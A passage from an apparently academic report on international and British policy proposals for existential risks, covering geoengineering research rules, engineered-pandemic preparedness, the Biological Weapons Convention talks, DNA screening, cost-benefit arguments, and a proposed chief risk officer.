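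The Global Priorities Project added ideas from its own brainstorming and from a joint session of the Oxford and Cambridge centres. It counted 107 proposals, fewer than the workshop alone had produced, presumably because it had merged or discarded some. It removed those that were too vague, that only one actor could pursue, or that did not concern the international community. Team members then scored the rest independently, in random order, for difficulty, value and the resources already going into them. They kept the top fifteen and added two more to represent missing categories. After further study and advice from specialists, the team cut the seventeen to six and then to three. More than 50 researchers and policymakers contributed to the process.

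Most of the reasons for dropping a proposal were practical. The team thought that making laboratories insure their riskiest pathogen research was plausible, but that it was a matter for synthetic biologists. It had doubts about the cost of agreements on emergency food stockpiles and about who would get the food after a global catastrophe. A United Nations forecasting body seemed unnecessary because an existential-risk organisation could do the forecasting itself. A proposal for a large increase in research funding reached the last six, but the team dropped it after feedback from a workshop. The published shortlist does not include the food prize.

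The boldest idea the team considered was to make recklessly creating a significant risk of human extinction a crime against humanity. That would require amending the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, which several important states have never ratified. The team had no objection in principle, but it did not recommend pursuing the idea for the time being because of doubts about feasibility. Such a law would be restrictive regulation, because states would adopt it by treaty and a court would try the accused.

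Cremer and Kemp worry that a small, like-minded field drifts toward drastic proposals. In this case, a group drawn heavily from that field, joined by diplomats and other specialists, produced a shortlist that included no force and no mass surveillance of citizens. But drastic ideas would probably have failed at this stage even if some participants had liked them, because the scoring favoured easier proposals and a foreign ministry was paying.

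### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space, most likely with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. The Global Priorities Project wanted diplomats to address it because a government facing severe warming would be strongly tempted to use it. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so cutting emissions cannot lower temperatures quickly, and solar geoengineering is the only known method that can do so cheaply.

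The method has its own dangers. If the world came to depend on a thick layer of particles and a war or pandemic interrupted the supply for more than a few months, the warming the layer had masked would arrive very fast. One country could also start spraying against others' wishes, and a rival might try to reverse the effect.

The recommendation covers only research. The team asked governments to learn about geoengineering and work toward codes of conduct or regulation suited to each experiment. Computer modelling would need no legal regime, while field tests that might harm neighbouring countries could need international rules. The team drew on the Oxford Principles, which include open publication and independent assessment, and on a draft code with a compensation scheme for people harmed by geoengineering. It took no position on rules for actual use, which might not fit the technology if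 written too early and might come after somebody had started if written too late.

The rules were partly meant to help research, since the team thought the lack of agreed norms might be holding back safe experiments. It judged that good rules would reduce a "non-negligible fraction" of all existential risk, but that rules could also do nothing or make matters worse, for instance by weakening the effort to cut emissions. It rated the chance of progress as relatively high because the field was tiny, with about $11 million in research funding in 2013. Briefing diplomats and drafting voluntary codes is routine institutional reform, while binding limits on field tests would be restrictive regulation.

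### Exercises for engineered pandemics

A natural disease that kills its victims quickly has less time to spread. The project feared that biologists would eventually be able to design a pathogen without this limit. In 2017 it was nearly impossible to make one that could end humanity, but costs were falling and more people were gaining the skills.

International bodies planned mostly for natural outbreaks, and their plans for deliberate attacks usually assumed a known disease such as plague or smallpox. An engineered pathogen, by contrast, might resist standard treatments and appear in several cities at once. Officials would also have to find out whether it came from an attack or a laboratory accident, so doctors and police would have to work together.

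The team therefore asked for international plans for such outbreaks, and for exercises to test them. The World Health Organization, Interpol and members of the Biological Weapons Convention would take part. In a table-top exercise, officials talk through an imaginary outbreak and say what they would do at each stage. In a functional exercise they carry out some of those actions, and a full-scale exercise also deploys people and equipment.

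The team expected the main benefit to be a clearer view of what was missing. It cited a smallpox exercise that helped persuade the American government to buy enough vaccine for every citizen in 2002. A table-top exercise seemed achievable, most easily within the European Union or among the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries. Major reform of the World Health Organization or the bioweapons treaty looked far harder. Thorough planning might also require governments to reveal their defences, which only countries that trust one another deeply would do. However, countries that distrust one another are the most likely to misread an outbreak of unknown origin.

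This is preparedness planning, which is routine. It brings security services into public health, and the team mentioned an earlier dispute over linking the two in the World Health Organization's regulations, but taking part in an exercise gives a police force no new powers.

The team attached a smaller request for money. The World Bank had just created a fund to help poor countries respond to outbreaks, with $500 million of insurance and up to $100 million in cash. The response to Ebola and the recovery from it had cost $7 billion, so the team asked donors to give more. (Requests for pandemic defence after 2020 were much larger.)

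### International attention to existential risk

The third recommendation is the vaguest. Its five options are official statements, further reports, training courses for diplomats, representation for future generations, and a United Nations office for existential risk. Members of the team had already taught a session at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. They thought a General Assembly resolution would probably change little at first but could be useful in later negotiations.

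The team found the impact of the options "extremely difficult to model" and could imagine every option succeeding on paper "yet lead[ing] to no tangible results". A weak office might do harm, because other departments could decide that the future was no longer their responsibility. The team also expected slow progress with long stalls. A state first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1986, and even that narrow agreement took 12 years to come into force.

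All five options are routine institutional reforms. The team had suggested the United Nations' disaster-reduction agency, UNDRR, as one possible host for the work, and UNDRR later worked with the International Science Council on a briefing note about hazards that could be catastrophic or existential.

### AI as a risk without a recommendation

The 2017 report describes AI as a possible cause of existential catastrophe. It cites a 2014 survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that. The report advises scepticism about these figures, but says superintelligence might upset the balance between states, help people build other dangerous technologies, or do grave harm its designers did not intend.

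Yet none of the three recommendations or the proposals on the published shortlist concerns AI. The team did not explain why, but the reason is probably its selection rules. It excluded proposals that mattered mainly to one research community, and AI safety was then largely a technical problem that researchers had only recently identified. The team also thought that capacity building often suited poorly understood risks better than direct action did.

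### Cambridge's advice on understanding the risks

In August 2019 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published a report for national governments, whereas the Oxford team had written for diplomats. The report, planned as the first of a series, dealt only with understanding global catastrophic risks. The centre left preparation and response for later reports. It argued that short political horizons, a shortage of technical expertise and a "failure of imagination" kept governments from seeing the dangers clearly.

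The centre offered 59 options in five groups. *Here's why no country is prepared for the wide range of global threats* (Recchia and Belfield, 2019) described measures that fit four of those groups. The example for research capability comes from the centre's own work.

| Group of options | A concrete measure |
|---|---|
| Improve risk management | A national risk assessment covering all hazards, as in Britain, which helps local responders prepare |
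| Make better decisions about the future | A parliamentary committee that advises on bills with long-range effects, as in Finland |
| Understand extreme risks as a whole | A strategy across all departments for studying causes, impacts, probabilities and timing |
| Improve futures analysis | Horizon scanning, the organised study of what might be coming, as in Singapore |
| Increase science and research capability | Regular meetings between senior civil servants and researchers, as in a Cambridge fellowship programme |

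All five measures are routine institutional reforms. This fits the aim of *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy*, in which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk set out to make proposals that governments can carry out "within the existing policy landscape". The centre said that some political systems might need structural reform, but it advised officials not to wait for that. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, made the same point when the University of Cambridge announced the report.

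Public-goods reasoning applies less strongly here, because a country that studies its own weak points keeps much of the benefit. Martin Rees, one of the centre's founders, appealed to national interest as well as global duty, though Recchia and Belfield repeated the warning that governments will be tempted to let others act. The harder problem is that a government could adopt all 59 options and be no safer until it acted on what it learned.

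In a survey first written for the Global Challenges Foundation, the centre's researchers also made a stronger proposal for international bodies (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024). They suggested exploring "tail risk treaties", under which states would rapidly step up action when early signs of catastrophic change appeared. The Oxford team had considered a climate treaty of this kind and narrowed it to geoengineering research. Agreeing on such a treaty in advance would be restrictive regulation. The actions it triggered would need to be judged separately, as would emergency powers in a national plan.

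AI featured more in the day-to-day advice of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk than in its list of options. The 2019 report warned that machines might revise their own goals and overpower their makers (Taub, 2019, *New Report Details How Humanity Could Destroy Itself*), but its five groups of options apply to every hazard. The centre told its management board in 2019 that it had recently advised a United Nations panel, a European Union expert group and a British advisory body on AI. The United Nations panel chose the centre's submission as one of five, out of more than 150, to feature at an online meeting. The centre also believed that it had influenced the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, though it did not name a passage that had changed.

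One institutional proposal was put into practice. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024), which first appeared in 2018, called for an all-party group of British parliamentarians to speak for future generations. Cambridge students mentored by the centre's researchers set one up. The group could not pass laws, but it could raise questions with legislators. Before Covid-19 was known, it held a meeting in Parliament on whether Britain was prepared for a global pandemic.

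## Money for pandemic defence and a stronger bioweapons treaty, 2020–2026

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Ord, then a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next century at about 3%, roughly thirty times his figure for nuclear war. His appendix lists more than 50 proposals for policy and research, six of which concern engineered pandemics. The only proposal in the appendix with a budget is for governments to raise spending on the Biological Weapons Convention from $1.4 million a year to as much as $80 million.

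In 2017 the Oxford team judged that major reform of the bioweapons treaty would be much harder than holding a pandemic exercise, and Ord later asked for both. The table lists all six proposals. The treaty proposal is split in two because its parts belong to different classes.

| Ord's proposal | Class |
|---|---|
| Raise the bioweapons treaty's budget from $1.4 million to as much as $80 million, and its staff to match | Routine institutional reform |
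| Give the treaty the power to investigate suspected breaches | Restrictive regulation, binding on states |
| Give the World Health Organization (WHO) more money and powers for rapid disease surveillance, diagnosis and control | Routine for the money; the powers depend on their content |
| Screen all DNA synthesis for dangerous pathogens, through international regulation if companies cannot achieve full coverage themselves | Restrictive regulation |
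| Make accidents in high-containment laboratories more transparent | Restrictive if reporting is compulsory, otherwise routine |
| Develop standards for information hazards and add them to existing reviews | Routine, unless the standards bind researchers |
| Run scenario exercises for severe engineered pandemics | Preparedness planning |

(An information hazard is true information that could help somebody cause harm, such as a recipe for a more contagious virus.)

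### A treaty without inspectors

Ord's model for a stronger treaty was the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its organisation in The Hague, the OPCW, has about 500 staff and sends inspectors to chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention has a small support unit in Geneva and no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

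The difference dates from the negotiations around 1970, when the Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory and Western governments thought biological weapons had so little military use that a ban without inspections was good enough. The Soviet Union then signed the treaty and built a very large secret weapons programme.

Cheating is also harder to detect with biological weapons than with chemical ones. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same tanks, and a government can destroy its stock of a pathogen and regrow it from a tiny sample, so counting stocks reveals little. In the 1990s the treaty's members began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen it. The talks stopped in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories without catching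 a determined cheat.

Ord's proposal avoids part of this objection, because investigating a specific suspicion is less intrusive than inspecting every large laboratory on a schedule. But investigators would still need access to the accused country, and the countries most worth investigating are the least likely to grant it.

In 2022 members agreed to reopen the subject and set up a working group on seven topics, including verification. They also asked the group to design two new bodies, one to advise on science and one to promote cooperation and assistance between members. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block the result. It failed to finish in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and carried on into 2026.

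CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from Geneva, names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority supported the general direction. The United States also questioned wording about legally binding verification. Countries that import biological equipment wanted to be able to challenge export refusals, but exporting countries insisted on making those decisions themselves. Still, by the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed 93.5% of the draft, formally or informally.

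That percentage makes the group look closer to success than it was. All the agreed text was provisional until members accepted the whole document, and the chair had set aside some of the most divisive questions. The draft provided for a further working group on verification, but delegates were still arguing over what that group could discuss. The last session was scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Even complete success would not have created the investigative power that Ord wanted.

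The money did not arrive either. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025) lists five officers and an intern from the support unit who served the meeting. Members could not agree on a programme of work and closed the meeting on the first of its three planned days. Three weeks earlier, members of the chemical weapons treaty had adopted a full programme and budget for the next two years (OPCW, 2025).

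The working group's Brazilian chair complained that the bioweapons treaty's budget "still mirrors a 20th century view of biological warfare" (CBW Events, *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2025). He expected the proposed increases to look striking as percentages but leave the budget tiny compared with those of the nuclear and chemical bodies. Even the routine half of Ord's proposal had therefore made little progress after six years.

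### Wildfire and stealth pandemics

The treaty restrains states, but Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on ways to alter wild species genetically, was more worried about individuals. Esvelt (2021) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that nobody was known to have a credible pandemic weapon, but that thousands of people would probably be able to acquire one in the near future. He called preventing this "a national security issue of the utmost importance". In the Copenhagen School's terms, this is the start of a securitizing move.

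In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) estimated that about 30,000 people had the skills to assemble a virus from synthetic DNA. He counted roughly 2,500 American doctorates in virology over twenty years, added at least three times as many people in related fields, and multiplied by three because the United States trains about a third of such scientists. In his view, the only thing stopping these people from starting a pandemic in 2022 was that no publicly known virus was a credible candidate. If researchers identified one and published its genome, all of them would be able to start a pandemic at once.

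*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw, Esvelt and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a pandemic could bring down a society. One is a "wildfire" pandemic, in which the virus kills more than 20% of patients and each patient would infect more than 5.5 others in a population without immunity. The greatest danger is that the workers who supply food, water, power and law enforcement die or reasonably refuse to go to work. People staying at home then have to go out to find food, which spreads the disease further.

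A "stealth" pandemic spreads with few or no symptoms and causes severe harm years later, like HIV but spreading much faster. By the time anyone falls seriously ill, most of humanity may carry it. Governments would have to act before then, relying on scientists' warnings that many people would not believe.

Gopal and colleagues think that neither kind is likely to arise naturally. Smallpox is the only disease in four thousand years of cities and trade that might qualify as a wildfire, so they put the natural risk at no more than 0.1% a year. They put the risk of a deliberate wildfire attack far higher, between low single-digit and low double-digit percentages a year. That estimate is for a world where the genetic blueprint for such a virus is widely available and people can still buy unscreened DNA, not for the present.

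Vaccines would probably come too late in either case. The United States aims to make a vaccine widely available within 130 days of sequencing a new virus. But the Omicron variant of Covid-19 infected about a quarter of North Americans and nearly half of Europeans within 100 days of being sequenced in 2021. Esvelt and his colleagues therefore looked for ways to prevent infection without waiting for medicine.

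### Screening, sequencing, protective equipment and clean air

Biologists buy most of their custom DNA from specialist companies. A company screens an order by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checking who the customer is. An industry group that supplies about 80% of the world market does this voluntarily. Other firms apparently avoid it because the software raises many false alarms that experts have to review. Benchtop machines that make DNA could weaken the system further, since their owners don't have to order it from a company.

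Esvelt wanted governments to make screening compulsory for every DNA order as soon as a free screening system existed, and to require it in DNA synthesis machines two years later. Honest customers would hardly notice the screening. He co-founded a non-profit foundation that offers a free system, SecureDNA, which encrypts orders so that the screening service cannot read customers' designs. He expected universal screening to cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold, but conceded that it would not stop well-resourced groups that can make their own DNA.

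Ordinary disease tests look for a known pathogen. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater from an aircraft. A computer counts the fragments each day and flags any that are increasing exponentially, because every pandemic must grow this way. The method could therefore catch a stealth virus that nobody had imagined. Esvelt estimated that monitoring wastewater at all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic network of the world's airports might cost only tens of millions.

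Protective equipment is the most important item for wildfire pandemics. Gopal and colleagues report that a correctly worn N95 mask stopped only 79–90% of coronavirus particles in tests, which might not persuade essential workers such as lorry drivers to keep working during a pandemic that kills a third of those infected. They want hoods or masks supplied with pumped, sterilised air that remove at least 99.97% of infectious particles, need no fitting and cost about $200. Esvelt estimated that essential workers make up just over 10% of the American population. Buying one unit each for 33 million workers would cost about $6.6 billion.

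The last measure is to clean indoor air, with better ventilation and with ultraviolet light that kills germs. In the 1940s, lamps mounted high on the walls of some American schools helped suppress tuberculosis, though they helped much less where children also shared unprotected buses. Light of a shorter wavelength, around 222 nanometres, appears harmless to people because it barely penetrates the skin. Gopal and colleagues calculate that the levels already permitted in North American workplaces can inactivate 90% of airborne viruses within a minute. They also want trials to test whether higher levels are safe.

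Sequencing, stockpiles and lamps are all ordinary preparedness planning. The wildfire plan as a whole is more exceptional, because it assumes that everybody without protective equipment will lock down and that soldiers can take over police duties. The equipment would make the lockdown bearable and perhaps shorter, and if every resident had it, there would be little reason for a lockdown.

### What governments paid for

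Most of the money requested after Covid-19 was for medicine. Over two-thirds of the funds in the American Pandemic Preparedness Plan of 2021 were for biomedical work, and President Biden's 2023 budget proposal included prototype vaccines as well as better protective equipment. Gopal and colleagues found in 2023 that no government had made large investments in stopping transmission itself. American health authorities began testing arriving air travellers in 2021, and later aircraft wastewater, but mainly for known pathogens.

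Governments made somewhat more progress on DNA screening. A 2024 US framework required recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024.

WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It explicitly denies WHO's staff any authority to impose lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination, so it is a cautious version of the "powers" in Ord's proposal. Countries could not sign it until they agreed on an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines made from them. In November 2026, they were still negotiating the annex and hoped to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

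### Whether the spending is worth it

In a chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley asked whether measures like these would pass the test that American agencies already apply to road safety. Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future should be a key moral priority. Shulman and Thornley take it seriously, but their calculation does not depend on it.

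The test puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If people would each pay $700 to lower their risk by one in 10,000, 10,000 of them would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses $11.8 million as its main figure and about $7 million as its lowest.

Shulman and Thornley defined a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Based on Ord's estimates, they assumed that the risk of such a catastrophe over the next century is 10% from AI, 5% from nuclear war and 3% from engineered pandemics. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade. An average American's risk of dying in one within ten years is then about 1%, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

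They projected that a package of measures against all three dangers, including protective equipment, pathogen detection and a stronger bioweapons treaty, would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They assumed it would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since at least five in nine people would die in a catastrophe, each American's risk of dying in one would fall by 0.055 points, saving an expected 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They also assumed that the government would pay the full cost at the start and that the whole benefit would come ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $510 billion of that would go to Americans who are already alive.

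The 0.1-point estimate is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley defended it by imagining a thousand versions of the world and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They thought 0.5 points was more reasonable. But nobody has measured the effect, and 0.1 points is about a twentieth of the starting risk, which is also a judgement. If the real risk were a tenth as large and the package removed the same share of it, the benefit would be about $65 billion and the package would fail the test.

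Cheap measures are much more likely to be worth the money. By the same method, a bioweapons treaty body that cost the United States the full $80 million a year would be worth funding if it lowered the risk of catastrophe over the decade by about one in 800,000.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that the usual longtermist case for preventing extinction is a poor basis for policy in a democracy. It rests on future lives, and many voters do not accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if those people never existed. They say the case also "overshoots" because, as Cremer and Kemp had warned, it can justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. A government that followed it might raise taxes and spend less on pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents were cut off from the rest of the world, and voters would soon remove that government.

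Cost-benefit analysis avoids this because it starts from what living citizens would pay for their own safety. Shulman and Thornley thought little protection would be lost by using it, because the most effective measures pass the test anyway and further spending brings diminishing returns. Their one allowance for the far future was that, if Americans came to care enough about it to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors might rebuild.

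They wanted longtermists to commit to this limit in politics and not to lobby privately for more. That commitment would address much of Cremer and Kemp's worry, but only as long as longtermists kept it.

### Limits on research and publication

A few of the requests would cost governments little but would ban things people are now free to do. Esvelt made most of them in 2022. The largest is a "pandemic test-ban treaty", modelled on the ban on nuclear tests, which would forbid the small group of experiments that show whether a virus could cause a pandemic. He thought the treaty needed only to stop reputable scientists who had not considered the danger, because nobody would believe results that a hostile group announced. He did not propose force against countries that refused to join, whereas Bostrom's 2002 proposal for dangerous technology included attacks on countries outside the agreement.

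Esvelt also wanted anyone who disclosed a pandemic-capable virus to be liable if somebody used it to cause a large enough disaster, for instance one that killed ten million people. Laboratories would have to carry insurance, so that professional analysts would put a price on the risk. He asked for independent security reviews before agencies fund risky projects. Liability, mandatory insurance and security reviews are also restrictive regulation. He asked the editors of leading journals to agree never to knowingly publish research with even a small chance of catastrophic misuse, which would involve no government measure if they did so voluntarily.

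Esvelt went further, recommending that intelligence agencies identify every extremist group whose ideology makes mass death or human extinction tolerable, and monitor all connections between its affiliates and people with the skills to build a virus. The beliefs he lists include the view that life contains so much suffering that it would be best if no more people were born. The recommendation doesn't limit surveillance to suspected plotters or require a court's supervision, conditions under which most people would accept it. As written, it would cover people because of their opinions, and also scientists who happen to know them. Its content therefore makes it an exceptional measure, though a far narrower one than the freedom tag.

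His case for the treaty compares the risk of a natural pandemic with the risk of deliberate release. He reported that more than a hundred times as many pandemic-capable viruses exist in nature as there are severe natural pandemics in a century, so any one virus that scientists identify has less than a 1% chance of causing a natural pandemic in that time. If publication creates a 1% chance each year that somebody releases the virus deliberately, it would be released once per century on average. Identifying it would then kill about a hundred people for every one it could save.

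The 1% is a guess. Esvelt calls it conservative and supports it with a few historical cases, including that of Seiichi Endo, a trained virologist who led the biological weapons work of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. At one in 10,000 a year the two sides would be about equal, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell that rate from 1%.

Many virologists oppose new limits. In 2023 Felicia Goodrum and more than 150 colleagues published *Virology under the Microscope*, which argued that experiments that give a virus new properties are a legitimate research method and described the oversight that American laboratories already faced. Supporters of virus hunting say that knowing which animal viruses are dangerous helps health workers prevent outbreaks and lets vaccine makers start work earlier. Others doubt that humans can design a pathogen worse than those that arise naturally.

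Esvelt replied that the banned experiments only show whether a virus can spread, and that vaccine research does not need them. He would spend the money on communities where animal viruses often reach people, so that they could sequence a new virus within a day and make 100,000 tests and 100,000 trial vaccine doses within ten days. He thought the claim about nature might have been true a decade earlier, but that biotechnology had since made it doubtful. He also pointed to the 1970s, when biologists paused their own work on recombinant DNA until they had discussed the risks. That precedent supports both sides, because the pause did little damage but the fears behind it turned out to be largely unfounded.

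Limits on publication have a poor record. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to withhold details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. It reversed its advice a few months later, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. The bioweapons treaty also encourages "the fullest possible exchange" of information for peaceful purposes, a promise that poorer members value. Esvelt suggested that countries leave essential pieces out of the genomes they share, whereas WHO's unfinished annex is meant to make them share samples and genetic sequences quickly and transparently.

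## A chief risk officer and better risk registers in Britain, 2021–2026

After Covid-19, researchers in Oxford, Cambridge and Whitehall asked the British government to change how it handles extreme risks of every kind, not just the kind that screening DNA orders or stockpiling masks protects against. They wanted a senior official in charge of risk, a national risk assessment that looked further ahead, and an outside body to check the government's work. Nearly all of these are routine institutional reforms, although the researchers justified them with some of the most alarming numbers in the field.

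### Three lines of defence

Ord's *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach to UK Risk* (2021) gave the most detailed version. Many companies, especially in finance, divide risk management into three "lines". The managers who run each part of the business are responsible for its risks. A separate risk department checks how well they manage those risks, and independent auditors check the work of both groups. Ord wanted the government to copy this arrangement for extreme risks.

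The first line would be eight small units inside departments and agencies, with 24 staff between them.

| Unit | Suggested home | Staff | Cost per year | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Business department | 3 | £260,000 | Tracking progress in AI research |
| Biological security | Health department | 6 | £514,000 | Getting DNA suppliers to screen orders |
| Extreme climate change | Business or environment department | 3 | £259,000 | Planning for the roughly 5% chance of more than six degrees of warming |
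| Defence and cybersecurity | Ministry of Defence | 3 | £272,000 | Keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons |
| Electrical grid | Business department or Cabinet Office | 2 | £182,000 | Protecting the grid from solar storms and attacks |
| Research | The national research funding agency | 3 | £248,000 | Commissioning work on better forecasting |
| Risk management | Cabinet Office or Treasury | 2 | £182,000 | Reforming the national risk assessment |
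| International | Foreign Office | 2 | £172,000 | Campaigning for a new treaty |

The second line would be a chief risk officer, with ten staff in an Office for Risk Management. The officer would be responsible overall for risk management across government, with the power to assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for the response. The office would check departments' plans, train officials and regularly assess how vulnerable the country was to each danger. If two disasters were equally likely and equally harmful, the one for which the country had no plan or spare equipment would need attention first.

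A National Extreme Risks Institute would be the third line. It would be a separate legal body outside government, with 13 staff, and would raise its own funds. Its experts would audit the government's work and send recommendations to the chief risk officer.

A severe solar storm is an example of a risk that the lines would handle together. It could damage the transformers that carry Britain's electricity, and repairs might take months. The grid unit would work out which equipment to protect. The chief risk officer would check the plan and name a minister to take charge if none had. The institute would look for anything both had missed, such as water pumps stopping when the power fails.

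British officials normally answer to ministers, so one who holds ministers to account would be unusual. Ord therefore wanted the officer to be very senior and to have vocal support from politicians and the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service. The officer would also report to an oversight committee chaired by the head of the institute. This is similar to companies where the chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and an independent board member.

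Ord thought the office would ideally be both an extension of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team, and a public body outside any department. These two aims are hard to reconcile. The institute's head would also oversee the official whose work the institute audited, giving the institute less independence than an auditor would usually want.

*Three lines of defence*, an earlier version that Ord sent to a parliamentary inquiry, recommended giving the job to a deputy national security adviser instead. That would have put extreme risks under the security establishment, as Hobson and Corry fear will happen. A chief risk officer fits better with Corry's idea of riskification, because most of the work is making the country less vulnerable.

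The most ambitious task for the international unit would be to lead calls for a Treaty on the Risks to the Future of Humanity. Guglielmo Verdirame, a British barrister, proposed the treaty in 2020. He thought the settlement after any international investigation of China's part in the pandemic should serve this larger purpose. Some international law already covered nuclear weapons and climate change, but none was broad enough to keep up with new dangers. Ord suggested that Britain start with like-minded countries such as Australia, Japan and New Zealand.

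Ord did not list what the treaty would oblige its members to do, so it is hard to classify. A shared process for identifying risks would be routine, and binding limits on members would be restrictive regulation. The plan also included United Nations Security Council resolutions, which can bind countries that never signed the treaty, so severe obligations would bring the plan closer to an exceptional measure. But China could veto any such resolution, and a treaty that began as a response to its conduct would give it a reason to.

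### £8.26 million a year and a one-in-six risk

Ord put the cost of the scheme at £8.26 million a year. About half, £4.12 million, would pay for the three lines themselves. The other £4.14 million would fund the chief risk officer's first changes, based on suggestions from experts at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. This included £2.19 million for AI expertise and for tracking AI progress, £1.63 million for defence and cybersecurity, and £318,000 for a senior official to connect biologists with the security services.

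These figures exclude a pool of free computing power for AI safety research and metagenomic sequencing across the National Health Service, neither of which Ord priced. He also listed several policy changes at zero cost, including mandatory screening of DNA orders, licences for amateur biology laboratories and a carbon charge whose revenue would go back to the public. These changes would cost the new units almost nothing, but firms and consumers would bear some costs. They are restrictive regulations, and the main exceptions in an otherwise routine plan.

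To justify the spending, Ord cited his estimate of a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He attributed the largest part of that risk to AI that does not share human aims, followed by engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers of human origin. He put the risk from climate change at one in 1,000 and the risk from all natural dangers together at one in 10,000. The parliamentary version includes a note that these are rough personal estimates and that other experts will differ.

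By a rough calculation, the scheme would be worth its cost even if it reduced the risk only slightly. Ord's estimate of one in six over a century is about 0.18% a year, if the risk is constant. If every such catastrophe killed all 67 million people in Britain, that would average about 120,000 British deaths a year. At £5 million a life, close to the lowest American figure that Shulman and Thornley used, preventing two of those deaths would justify the scheme's cost. The scheme would therefore have to reduce the risk by about one part in 60,000. If Ord's estimate were a hundred times too high, a reduction of one part in 600 would still be enough.

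The real threshold is somewhat higher, since an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. But the case for the scheme depends more on whether 48 people could change what the government does than on whether the one-in-six figure is right.

### What was wrong with the national risk assessment

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. Departments estimate the likelihood and impact of each risk, and the Cabinet Office compiles the results. Other countries admired the system before Covid-19, and Ord accepted that it was good by international standards. His criticisms drew on a study by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, who were affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

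They found that the assessment tended to exclude unlikely or emerging dangers, partly because it looked only two years ahead. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the parliamentary inquiry that "if you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer." A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 2% chance of happening within two years, but a 14% chance within fifteen.

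The assessment also relied too heavily on recent events. Ord gave the example of volcanic ash, which officials added in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland in 2010 and 2011 had disrupted air travel. Records from the 1700s had long shown that such an event was likely. James Arbuthnot, who chaired the inquiry, described the opposite mistake in a House of Lords (2023) debate. He said that officials had once rated a great solar storm as a one-in-100-year event, then changed the rating to one in 200 years when more than a century had passed without one.

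The best-known error is the 2017 register's estimate that emerging infectious diseases could cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, Covid-19 had killed about 211,000 people in Britain. Pandemics had been in the government's highest category of risk for a decade, but it had planned for influenza and treated other new diseases as a much smaller problem.

Hilton and Baylon also objected that each risk description reflected what officials thought it reasonable to plan for, so the worst plausible version might never appear. Nobody had the job of checking whether departments' plans were adequate. The influenza strategy, for instance, contained no plan for a lockdown.

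Treasury rules discouraged spending on rare disasters even when officials had identified them. The Green Book, the government's guide to judging projects, reduces the value of future benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3.5% a year, preventing £1 billion of damage in thirty years is worth about £356 million today. Ord wanted the rate to fall faster over long periods. He also wanted officials to stop treating a benefit as less valuable merely because it comes later, and to acknowledge that the formula does not work for a disaster that might shrink the whole economy.

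### What Future Proof and the Cambridge centre added

In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience took these ideas to a wider audience with *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), which combined the three lines with recommendations on biosecurity, AI and research. The report left out climate change and nuclear security because officials already paid more attention to those. Axios, in *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021), called the report required reading for leaders around the world.

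Ord and his co-authors proposed a more independent institute. It would answer to Parliament and ideally be funded by an endowment, which later governments could not cut. Its experts would have security clearance to see secret assessments, and it would publish a major report alongside each national risk assessment and spending review. They took the idea partly from Switzerland, where an independent institute offers its own view of national risks. They also asked for a permanent "red team", costing £800,000 a year, to find weak points in the government's plans.

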